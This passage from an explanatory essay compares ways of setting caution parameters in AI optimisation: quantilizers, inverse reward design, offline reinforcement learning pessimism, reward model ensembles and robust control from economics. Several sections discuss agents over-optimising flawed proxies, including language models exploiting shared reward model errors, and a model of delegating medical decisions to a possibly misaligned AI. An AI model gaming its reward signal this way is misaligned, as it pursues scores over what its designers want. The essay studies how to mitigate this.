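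In this invented example, true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for reliable actions and 10 for unreliable ones. Bayes' theorem then gives an action's expected true value from its proxy score and the share of actions that are unreliable.

| Proxy score | Expected true value if 1 action in 10 is unreliable | Expected true value if 1 action in 1,000 is unreliable |
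|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| 3.5 | 0.66 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the true share is 1 in 10 and the agent can choose any action in the table. An agent that maximises the proxy takes the action scoring 10, which is worth 0.10 on average. A Bayesian that knows the true share takes the action scoring 2.5 and gets the 2.00 it expects. A Bayesian that believes the share is 1 in 1,000 takes the action scoring 3.5, expecting 3.33 but getting 0.66. The mistaken Bayesian still does better than the proxy maximiser, but it now over-optimises its own flawed estimate.

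The team call this a second-level Goodhart's law. They doubt that adding a prior over possible errors in the first prior would help, because it would only move the problem up another level. In the example, the assumed share of unreliable actions is part of the prior, but it works much like a conservatism dial, since raising it makes the agent settle for lower scores. The advantage of putting it in the prior is that the designer can check it against evidence, if she has some way of finding out which actions are unreliable.

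### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built an agent with a probability distribution over rewards. In their example, a designer who never considers lava writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot treats her function as evidence about what she wants, and works out which true rewards would have made it a good choice in the environment she had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it, and the robot remains uncertain which is correct.

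The inference has its own setting, β, for how good the designer is at writing reward functions. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot acts as if it had watched the designer give β demonstrations, so a higher β gives her reward function more weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot on maps that were 5% lava. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers describing each square, none of which directly indicated lava. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Inference was harder for the other robot because it considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, and the designer's reward no longer had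 that form.

However, the probabilities alone didn't make the robot cautious. A robot that maximises expected reward ignores this kind of uncertainty, so if lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, it will cross the lava to save a step. So the researchers added a worst-case planner, which draws a sample of possible rewards and judges each path by the lowest one.

This planner worked considerably better when it took the minimum separately at each step than when it took it over the whole path. It also needed a reference point, which can affect its choice. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one possible reward and 3 under another, while B is worth 2 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 2, so the planner chooses A. If we measure both actions relative to B, A is worth 8 and −1 and B is worth 0 and 0, so the planner chooses B. An expected-reward planner would choose A either way. The researchers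 tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each path with typical behaviour in the training environment.

The number of sampled rewards also affects how cautious this planner is. If lava is harmful under 10% of the possible rewards, a sample of five includes at least one of those rewards 41% of the time, and a sample of 50 does so more than 99% of the time. So the method still has a conservatism dial, split between β and the planner. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also describes several ways to carry out a separate risk-averse planning step.

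Armstrong's argument suggests that a designer who thinks unfamiliar terrain is more often harmful than helpful could instead put that belief in the prior. If lava has a 60% chance of being worth −10 and a 40% chance of being worth 10, its average value is −2, and a robot maximising expected reward will make a short detour. The robot would still enter unfamiliar terrain that it had good reason to think was valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' worst-case robot tends to avoid even unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a giant pot of gold in their example. They expected that an important use of the robot's uncertainty would be to ask the designer further questions.

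### Does the data favour pessimism?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Developers usually make such agents pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether this pessimism is statistically justified. They studied a simple problem in which the agent picks one action from a list. The agent scores each action as its average recorded reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data.

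| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Score if α = −1 | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

In this invented example, the pessimist picks A, the neutral agent picks B and the optimist picks C. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, where the loss is the shortfall from the best action. A designer therefore can't use the minimax criterion to decide whether α should be positive or negative. They also showed that for any rule, there are problems on which some other minimax-optimal rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

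Their argument for pessimism depends on what the data is likely to cover. A pessimist does well if the data includes many trials of a good action, while an optimist does well if it includes many trials of every bad action, which is a more demanding condition. If there are ten actions and the data thoroughly covers a random five, the researchers' upper limit on the shortfall is lower for the pessimist than for the optimist with a probability of at least 251/252. With two actions and one of them well covered, this probability can be as low as one half. In simulations of actual performance, the pessimist also did best on a larger share of problems as the number of actions rose.

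So a negative α can express a belief about how people collected the data. Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that favours pessimism without using a prior. It divides the shortfall by the difficulty of estimating how good the best action is, which gives more weight to problems where the data describes the best action well. Like the weights in the pinball problem, this weight could represent either a belief or a value.

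### Agents that learn while acting

The inverse reward design robot had to choose its path without learning more about the reward. If an agent can learn from its mistakes as it acts, maximising expected reward no longer means ignoring uncertainty. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues showed in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) that the best Bayesian policy in offline reinforcement learning generally depends on what the agent has seen since training ended.

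In their proof, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with an exit at one end, n steps away, but doesn't know which end. A policy that remembers what has happened can walk to one end and then, if necessary, to the other, which takes 2n steps on average. A policy that depends only on the agent's current position needs at least n²/2 steps. When n = 100, the first policy takes 200 steps on average and the second takes at least 5,000, however pessimistic it is.

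They tested the idea in a room with four doors, where a photograph shows which door is unlocked. An adaptive agent had five value functions, which estimate future reward, and gave more weight to those whose predictions came true. It often escaped even when only one of the five was right about which door the photograph showed. A pessimistic agent did worse than an agent with a single value function, sometimes standing still because at least one estimate gave every door a low value. After training on 1,000 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 79% of new mazes and the pessimistic agent solved 75%. After training on only 200, they solved 31% and 23%.

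The gains were smaller on D4RL, a standard set of recorded data for simulated robots. On data from a mediocre walking robot, the adaptive agent scored 90.3 and the pessimistic method it was based on scored 87.9. In this experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used that pessimistic method to train the individual value functions, so the adaptive agent's estimates still contained a dial.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalty on uncertainty. Their first example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 turns. The data covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine. The Bayesian agent tries the second for a while and then settles on the better one. Suppose the second machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the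 time, with equal probability, and ten turns are enough to tell which. The Bayesian agent then earns 47 in the bad case and 80 in the good case. Its average is 63.5, compared with 50 for the cautious agent.

For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues trained 100 models of the environment to approximate the agent's beliefs, then trained the agent on experience simulated by these models. Without a penalty, the agent tended to overestimate the future rewards of unfamiliar actions. Longer simulated runs reduced this problem because the agent relied less on its estimate of rewards after the run ended. For instance, if each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, that estimate has a weight of 90% after 10 steps but only 0.7% after 500.

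The resulting agent, Neubay, set a new best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. Across D4RL's walking and running tasks it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. The gap was much larger on maze tasks with a simulated ant, where Neubay scored 28.8 against 64.9. Neubay was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low-quality data or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre data and narrow coverage.

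Ni and colleagues also tested Neubay with the penalty put back in. The last two rows exclude tasks on which Neubay scored roughly zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | Penalty 0.04 | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
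| Ant mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, the penalty helped little or did harm. But on one dataset from a hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and the tasks that benefited most each needed a different value. A designer who wants these gains has to keep the penalty and tune it for each task.

Neubay has other settings that limit how far the agent trusts its models. One stops an imagined run when the models' predictions differ too much. The default limit is the largest disagreement found on the recorded data, and it worked best almost everywhere. When the researchers lowered the limit so that 10% of the recorded data exceeded it, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. They also tuned the learning rate and the proportion of real to imagined experience for each dataset. A higher proportion of real experience is a mild form of caution. They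 chose both settings by testing agents in the true environment, as is usual on these benchmarks, but a designer worried about a dangerous first mistake can't do this.

So the uncertainty penalty is gone, but other settings now do part of what it did. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Trying an unknown slot machine is sensible because a bad one wastes only a few turns. If the machine could destroy the agent, an expected-reward calculation would account for this only if the models included the possibility. A later paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still calls the Bayesian approach a promising direction, because it treats untried actions as uncertain instead of assuming they are bad or good.

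### Ensembles of reward models

Developers who train several reward models and combine their scores are approximating a prior over rewards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two rules for combining the scores, taking the lowest or subtracting a variance penalty from the mean. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. When the language model wrote several answers and the ensemble picked one, these rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. When the researchers trained the language model with reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and together with a small KL penalty, they prevented it without lowering performance. The researchers still had to choose the strength of the KL penalty and a rule for combining the scores.

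Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced this kind of exploitation without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their reward models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. If every reward model overrates long answers, for instance, neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement will correct the mistake, however large the penalty. This is Demski's missing hypothesis in practice. A KL penalty can still limit the damage, since it restricts how far the language model can move towards long answers even when all the reward models score them highly.

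## Is the dial a defect or an honest statement?

A dial can be useful even when the designer's prior is wrong, but this leaves open what the setting means and whether the designer must justify it. Macroeconomists had a similar dispute around 2000, when Hansen, Sargent and others began to design monetary policy that would work even if their economic models were wrong. The pessimism parameter θ comes from their method, robust control.

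### Extract the prior and judge it

Christopher Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), argued that minimax methods are shortcuts to a prior and do not improve on having one. Policymakers who follow a reasonable-looking procedure may never notice that it implies beliefs they would reject if they saw them written down. Sims wanted them to work out the prior behind a minimax policy, compare it with more direct assessments of their beliefs, and discard the policy if the prior makes no sense.

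The same check works on a quantilizer. Suppose a designer raises q from 10% to 50% for safety, and proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 50% setting is best if hidden costs average 12.5 points across ordinary human behaviour. She may find that figure absurd. If she is sure the average is no more than 2, a 20% quantilizer guarantees her an average of at least 80 points after hidden costs, while a 50% quantilizer can't average more than 75 even with no hidden costs.

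Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, ran this kind of check with four models that the European Central Bank used. The minimax policy reduced average performance only moderately, but the priors that would justify it put heavy weight on the model with the highest losses. A central banker who doubts that model has a specific reason to doubt the policy.

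Sims also complained that robust policies guarded against the wrong errors. Economists guarded against small mistakes in a model's coefficients but assumed answers to bigger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether a low inflation target risks a deflationary spiral.

One of his examples shows how this can happen by accident. Someone wants ax to be close to a target y and must choose x without knowing a exactly. If a has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the best choice is x = 0.8y, so a target of 10 calls for 8. Economists often write such models in terms of deviations from a normal state, which here would be x = y = 10. An analyst who does this applies the factor of 0.8 only to changes in the target. If the target rises to 11, he chooses 10.8, although the best choice is 8.8. A developer makes a similar mistake by carefully tuning a penalty on disagreement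 among reward models that all share the same error.

Behaviour often leaves the prior undetermined, which is a problem for Sims's check. Hansen and Sargent give an extreme case in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023). A forecaster has a model in which everything is normally distributed, and an adversary distorts it to make her squared errors as large as possible. The worst distortion raises the variance but leaves the mean unchanged. Her forecast is therefore the same however cautious she is, and nobody could recover her dial setting from her forecasts, let alone a prior.

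Sims can accept this, because his check doesn't require a unique prior. The designer who was sure that hidden costs average no more than 2 could reject a q of 50% without settling any of her other beliefs. He also didn't think that writing down a prior guarantees a good one. He noted that people who do a formal Bayesian analysis are likely to use conventional priors without examining everything those priors imply.

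### Defend a bound instead of a prior

Hansen and Sargent consider an economist who has a few models and knows that all of them are simplifications. To put a prior on every way they could be wrong, she would need probabilities for a vast number of alternatives, most of which nobody has described. She may still be able to say roughly how far wrong her models could be. If so, one number for that distance is an honest statement of what she knows, and with a full prior she would be claiming to know more than she does. Marinacci and colleagues (2025) give axioms that lead to a decision criterion of this kind, so it has an axiomatic foundation, as expected utility does.

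Hansen and Sargent also examine the number. Their calculation produces a cautious policy and a worst-case distribution that would justify it. They recommend studying how this distribution changes as the dials turn, following advice the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1952. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, another of their papers, also applies Good's advice to check whether the worst-case prior is plausible.

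Suppose three models predict that a plan will earn 10, 8 and 2 points, and the designer gives them equal weight. If an adversary can change the weights at a price of θ per unit of KL divergence, it multiplies each weight by exp(−prediction/θ) and rescales:

| θ | Weight on the model predicting 10 | Weight on the model predicting 8 | Weight on the model predicting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 33% | 33% | 33% |
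| 20 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

A designer who finds a 67% weight on the third model plausible, but not a 94% weight, has a reason to set θ closer to 5 than to 2. She also learns that the third model deserves more study, because her caution depends mostly on it.

This is close to what Sims asked for, but the two sides still disagree about what the worst-case distribution represents. Sims treats it as a possible description of what the policymaker believes. Hansen and Sargent use it to find the errors that should concern her most, even if she doesn't think they are likely.

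Sims's complaint about the choice of errors applies to a bound as much as to a prior. A designer who assumes the average overstatement is at most 0.5 has claimed less than one who specifies a full distribution of errors, so she has less to defend. But she can still be wrong about the average, and she has ruled out other kinds of error if her bound doesn't allow for them.

### Describe the choice without explaining it

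A third position is that the prior played no part in the designer's choice. The commenter on *Complete Class* who called the weights behind Nash bargaining a rationalization was making this point. Demski agreed and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would follow. One suggestion in the discussion was to start from bargainers with different ideas of fairness, who have reason to reject some deals that would benefit everyone.

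Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Arguments from dominated strategies establish that an agent should behave as if it had some prior, but they don't establish which prior, or that the agent should decide by writing one down. A prior fitted to someone's choices afterwards "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse".

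For example, someone may have imprecise probabilities, which are a set of distributions instead of a single one. Under a rule called maximality, she rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose the pinball designer has no reviewer and thinks that any chance of a flaw from 10% to 30% is reasonable. Trapping the ball is better below 1/6 and normal play is better above it, so she can't rule out either. She then picks normal play for another reason, such as a reluctance to reward anything that looks like cheating. She doesn't believe that the chance is at least 1/6, although an observer could say she acts as if it were.

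Critics object that this is too permissive. Take the investor who thought an asset had a 30% to 60% chance of paying 10. She may decline to pay 4 for a ticket that pays 10 if the asset pays, and later decline to pay 5 for a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 9 and are certain to pay 10, so she has missed a sure profit. Clifton and DiGiovanni point to a version of the rule that compares whole plans and protects against sure losses. If the investor knows that both offers are coming, comparing plans also rules out declining both, without requiring her to settle on a single probability, because buying both is better under every distribution.

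Frequentist statisticians can also justify a choice without a prior by proving that a procedure performs well whatever happens. Jacob Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* illustrates this with horse betting. A gambler who sees other people's bets before placing his own can guarantee that he will eventually do almost as well as the best of them.

Suppose the gambler follows ten tipsters over 1,000 races, and each tipster's loss on a race is between 0 and 1. He starts with equal weights and divides his stake in proportion to them. After each race he multiplies each tipster's weight by exp(−0.136 × loss). This guarantees that his average loss per race will be at most 0.034 above the best tipster's, even if someone fixes the races. The multiplication looks like Bayesian updating, but 0.136 comes from a formula, √(8 ln 10/1,000), that depends only on the number of tipsters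 and races, not on any belief about the tipsters. For 10,000 races it would be 0.043.

Clifton and DiGiovanni, who also reject the demand for a precise prior, explain why guarantees like this don't help with the decisions they care about. The gambler learns the result of every race and can always bet again, whereas someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe sees only indirect signs of success and may not get a second attempt. Many conservatism dials are meant for the second kind of situation, so their designers can't justify a setting by its long-run performance.

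The third position is usually right about how people choose settings. A designer who arrived at λ = 3 by trial and error never believed that there was a 25% chance of a flaw. But Sims's check doesn't depend on where the number came from. Suppose she is confident that the chance of a flaw is only 1%, and that the trick would lose 10 points if there is one. The trick is then worth 2 − 12 × 0.01 = 1.88 points more than normal play on average, and her agent gives this up every time, so she has a reason to change λ even though no prior produced it.

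### Setting a dial from a measurement

Some of the dispute would go away if designers could measure the right setting. For a quantilizer, the natural quantity to measure is how much the proxy overstates true utility on average over the base distribution, which is how Kosoy defined k. A designer could sample actions from the base distribution, have people judge each action's true utility, and average the overstatements.

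A few rare errors can make up most of the average. If one action in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 500 and the rest have none, the true average is 0.5. A sample of 100 actions will miss the costly ones about 90% of the time. In that case, the designer would estimate k as 0 and build a maximiser. She needs about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Suppose she checks 3,000 actions and finds no errors. She can be fairly confident that errors affect fewer than one action in 1,000, but to turn this into a budget she needs to know how large an error could be. If the limit is 500, k could be as high as 0.5, and q should be 10%. If the limit is 5,000, k could be as high as 5, and q should be about 32%. She can't get the limit from the data, so she has to judge it herself. She also has to judge how far to trust the people who assessed the actions, since they may overlook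 the same things that the proxy leaves out.

She could measure the correlation between the proxy and true utility instead. Laidlaw and colleagues take correlation as their starting point in *Correlated Proxies*. The basic guarantee follows from a standard inequality. Let r be the correlation under the base distribution γ, and let a be the amount by which a policy π raises the average proxy score, in standard deviations. Let D be the average of (π/γ − 1)² under γ, which measures how far π departs from γ. Compared with imitating γ, the policy changes true utility by at least

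r·a − √((1 − r²)(D − a²))

standard deviations. The first term is the part of the proxy's gain that should carry over. The second is the most that an adversary could take away using errors unrelated to the proxy score. For a quantilizer D is 1/q − 1, and with evenly spread scores a is about 1.73(1 − q). The guaranteed changes are:

| q | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.29 | −0.29 | −1.44 |
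| 25% | +0.67 | +0.35 | −0.34 |
| 50% | +0.56 | +0.39 | 0.00 |

Of the three values of q, 25% has the best guarantee at a correlation of 0.9, and 50% has the best at 0.8. So if the designer wants a guarantee, even a correlation that most people would call high supports only mild optimisation. Whether she wants one is a judgement about caution, which she can't settle by measurement.

Rare errors distort this measurement too. If one action in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 500, unrelated to its score, the true correlation is about 0.88. A sample that misses those actions will show a correlation of 1.

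Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, set θ according to which models the available data could rule out. Suppose a statistician sees data from either the agent's model or the adversary's worst-case model, and guesses whichever model makes the data more probable. The detection-error probability is the chance that this guess is wrong, averaged over the two models. It is 50% when the models are indistinguishable and falls as they differ more or the data accumulate. Anderson and colleagues want agents to guard against models that are hard to tell from their own, but not against models that the data would quickly rule out.

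In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, option A had a variance of 4, and the adversary lowered its mean by 4/θ. With n past rewards from A, the detection-error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable is below −√n/θ. A designer can solve this for θ:

| Past rewards | θ for a 10% error | Cut in A's mean | θ for a 25% error | Cut in A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
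| 25 | 3.9 | 1.03 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 0.51 | 14.8 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 15.6 | 0.26 | 29.7 | 0.13 |

The method gives the designer a rule for relaxing her caution as data arrive. The adversary's cut halves when the data quadruple, as the standard error of an average does. But she still has to choose between 10% and 25%, which has as much effect as nearly quadrupling the data. She also has to decide which option to calibrate on. At θ = 7.8, 100 past rewards give an error of 10% for option A but about 33% for option B, whose variance is only 0.5.

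The method fails for behaviour that the data don't contain, such as the trapping trick if nobody in the pinball recordings used it. The detection-error probability is then 50% at every θ, so the data can't limit how pessimistic the agent should be about the trick. More recordings without the trick wouldn't change this. The agents that Anderson and colleagues describe also have too little data to tell their models apart, but they could do so with a long enough record.

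### Working without one fixed value

Several papers from 2026 try to spare designers from choosing a single setting. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) considers predictions from systems such as neural networks, which are usually accurate but have no useful guarantee. A decision maker who prepares only for typical errors has no protection against larger ones, but if she prepares for the largest error she can't rule out, the resulting guarantee may be worthless.

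They look for a decision that does reasonably well at every error size. For each size, they compare the decision's worst case with the best worst case available to someone who knew the size in advance. They call the difference adversarial regret and limit it across all sizes at once. Minimising ordinary regret can reward chasing good outcomes. In their example of choosing where to put a delivery hub, the site that minimises the largest ordinary regret does worse than the site chosen by trusting the forecast, both when the forecast is right and in the worst case at every error size.

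The idea transfers easily to a quantilizer whose designer doesn't know the budget k. If s is the best q for the true budget, a quantilizer's guarantee falls short of the best one by 50(q − s)²/q points in the running example. The table gives the shortfall for budgets up to 12.5:

| q | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
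| 50% | 25 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

A q of 25% has the smallest maximum shortfall, at 12.5 points. To find it, the designer had to name the largest budget she would allow, though not the true one. If she had allowed budgets up to 50, the same method would have given 50%. This q also still implies a budget, because 25% is the setting that suits someone who is sure that k is 3.125. Kurtz and van Parys offer both absolute and relative guarantees, so the designer also has to decide whether being 10 points short matters more when the best guarantee is 20 than when it is 90.

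Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train agents that receive slightly false observations because of sensor noise or an attacker. Developers usually choose the weight λ on the robustness penalty by trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead require the agent's worst-case performance to stay above a limit d. The training process then adjusts λ, raising it when the agent violates the requirement and lowering it when the agent meets it.

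Suppose a quantilizer has a budget of 0.5, and the designer wants the highest mean proxy score that keeps the guaranteed payoff at or above 87.5. The best q is 5%, which gives a mean score of 97.5 and a worst expected cost of 10. The learned weight λ is then 1/3, which means that raising the guarantee by a small amount would lower the mean score by a third as much. With a budget of 0.72, q is 9% and λ is about 1.29. With a budget of 1, no quantilizer can guarantee 87.5, so λ would keep rising.

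So the learned λ depends on the designer's requirement and on how hard the task makes it to meet, and she can't read it as the odds that the reward is wrong. She now uses her judgement to choose d and the size of the false observations that the agent must withstand. This is probably an improvement, because people can discuss an acceptable worst case more easily than a bare weight. Andam and colleagues also describe a version that requires only that the worst case keep improving during training. With that version she doesn't have to choose d, but she still has to choose the size of the false observations.

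Fudenberg and Liang (2026) don't look for a single answer in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares her goals lets it decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer can fix the share of each patient group that the AI treats, and limit how much its data reveal about who will benefit.

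Suppose 40% of a group would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. If she gives the AI unlimited data and lets it treat 40% of the group, it could treat exactly the people who would benefit, for a payoff of 0.4, or only people it will harm, for −0.4. Suppose she instead lets it treat 25% and restricts the data so that it can identify people who are certain to benefit, but nobody's chance of benefiting, given the data, is below 20%. The best payoff is then 0.25. In the worst case, the AI treats people with a 20% chance of benefiting, for a payoff of 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15.

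A designer who puts a weight of 55% on the worst case and 45% on the best would reject the first arrangement, which scores −0.04, and accept the second, which scores 0.03. Fudenberg and Liang find that this asymmetry holds generally. When treatment is unlikely to help a group, the designer should never limit how clearly the data can identify those who would benefit, but may need to limit how clearly the data can identify those who would be harmed. As she puts less weight on the worst case, she should extend delegation from groups where the outcome is most uncertain to groups where it is more predictable.

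Plotting the best and worst cases for every weight gives a frontier that people with different attitudes to risk can all use, but somebody still has to choose a point on it. The worst case assumes both that the AI is misaligned and that the data relate to patients' outcomes in the most harmful way the restrictions allow, so a weight of 55% isn't simply a 55% chance that the AI is misaligned. The second assumption changes whenever the designer changes the restrictions, which means the weight doesn't correspond to a fixed prior.

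### What a designer would have to disclose

None of these methods removes judgement, so whether a dial is honest depends largely on what the designer publishes with it. A bare "q = 10%" gives critics almost nothing to check. For the quantilizer in the running example, a fuller statement would cover five things:

| What to disclose | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Recorded human behaviour, not a model that imitates it | An imitator may do things that no person would |
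| Permitted errors | The proxy can overstate true utility but never understate it | If hidden benefits can reach 1 point, the best q is about 17% |
| Budget | The average overstatement is at most 0.5 | A budget of 2 calls for a q of 20% |
| Utility scale | Scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and a hidden cost of 1 cancels one point | If scores run to 1,000 and the budget stays at 0.5, the best q is about 3% |
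| Response to evidence | Audit 3,000 actions a year and recalculate q from the result | A q that never changes ignores what the audits find |

The details differ for other dials. A developer who uses a KL penalty should say how quickly she thinks the reward model's large errors become rare, since she assumes a rate when she sets τ. With an impact penalty, she should say which other goals she has in mind and how she compares their points with the task's. With a pessimism parameter, she should say which uncertainties it covers and whether it represents doubt about a model or dislike of risk, because observers often can't tell from the agent's behaviour.

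Some designers have no belief to report. If a designer tried six values of the dial and kept the one that scored best, she should disclose the values, the test environments and the measure of success. Inventing a prior afterwards would make the choice look better founded than it was. She should also say whether the tests included the kind of failure the dial is meant to prevent.

A disclosed setting can still be bad, but other people can find out that it is. If next year's audit shows an average overstatement of 2, anyone can see that the quantilizer's designer was wrong about the budget and that, by her own rule, q should now be 20%.
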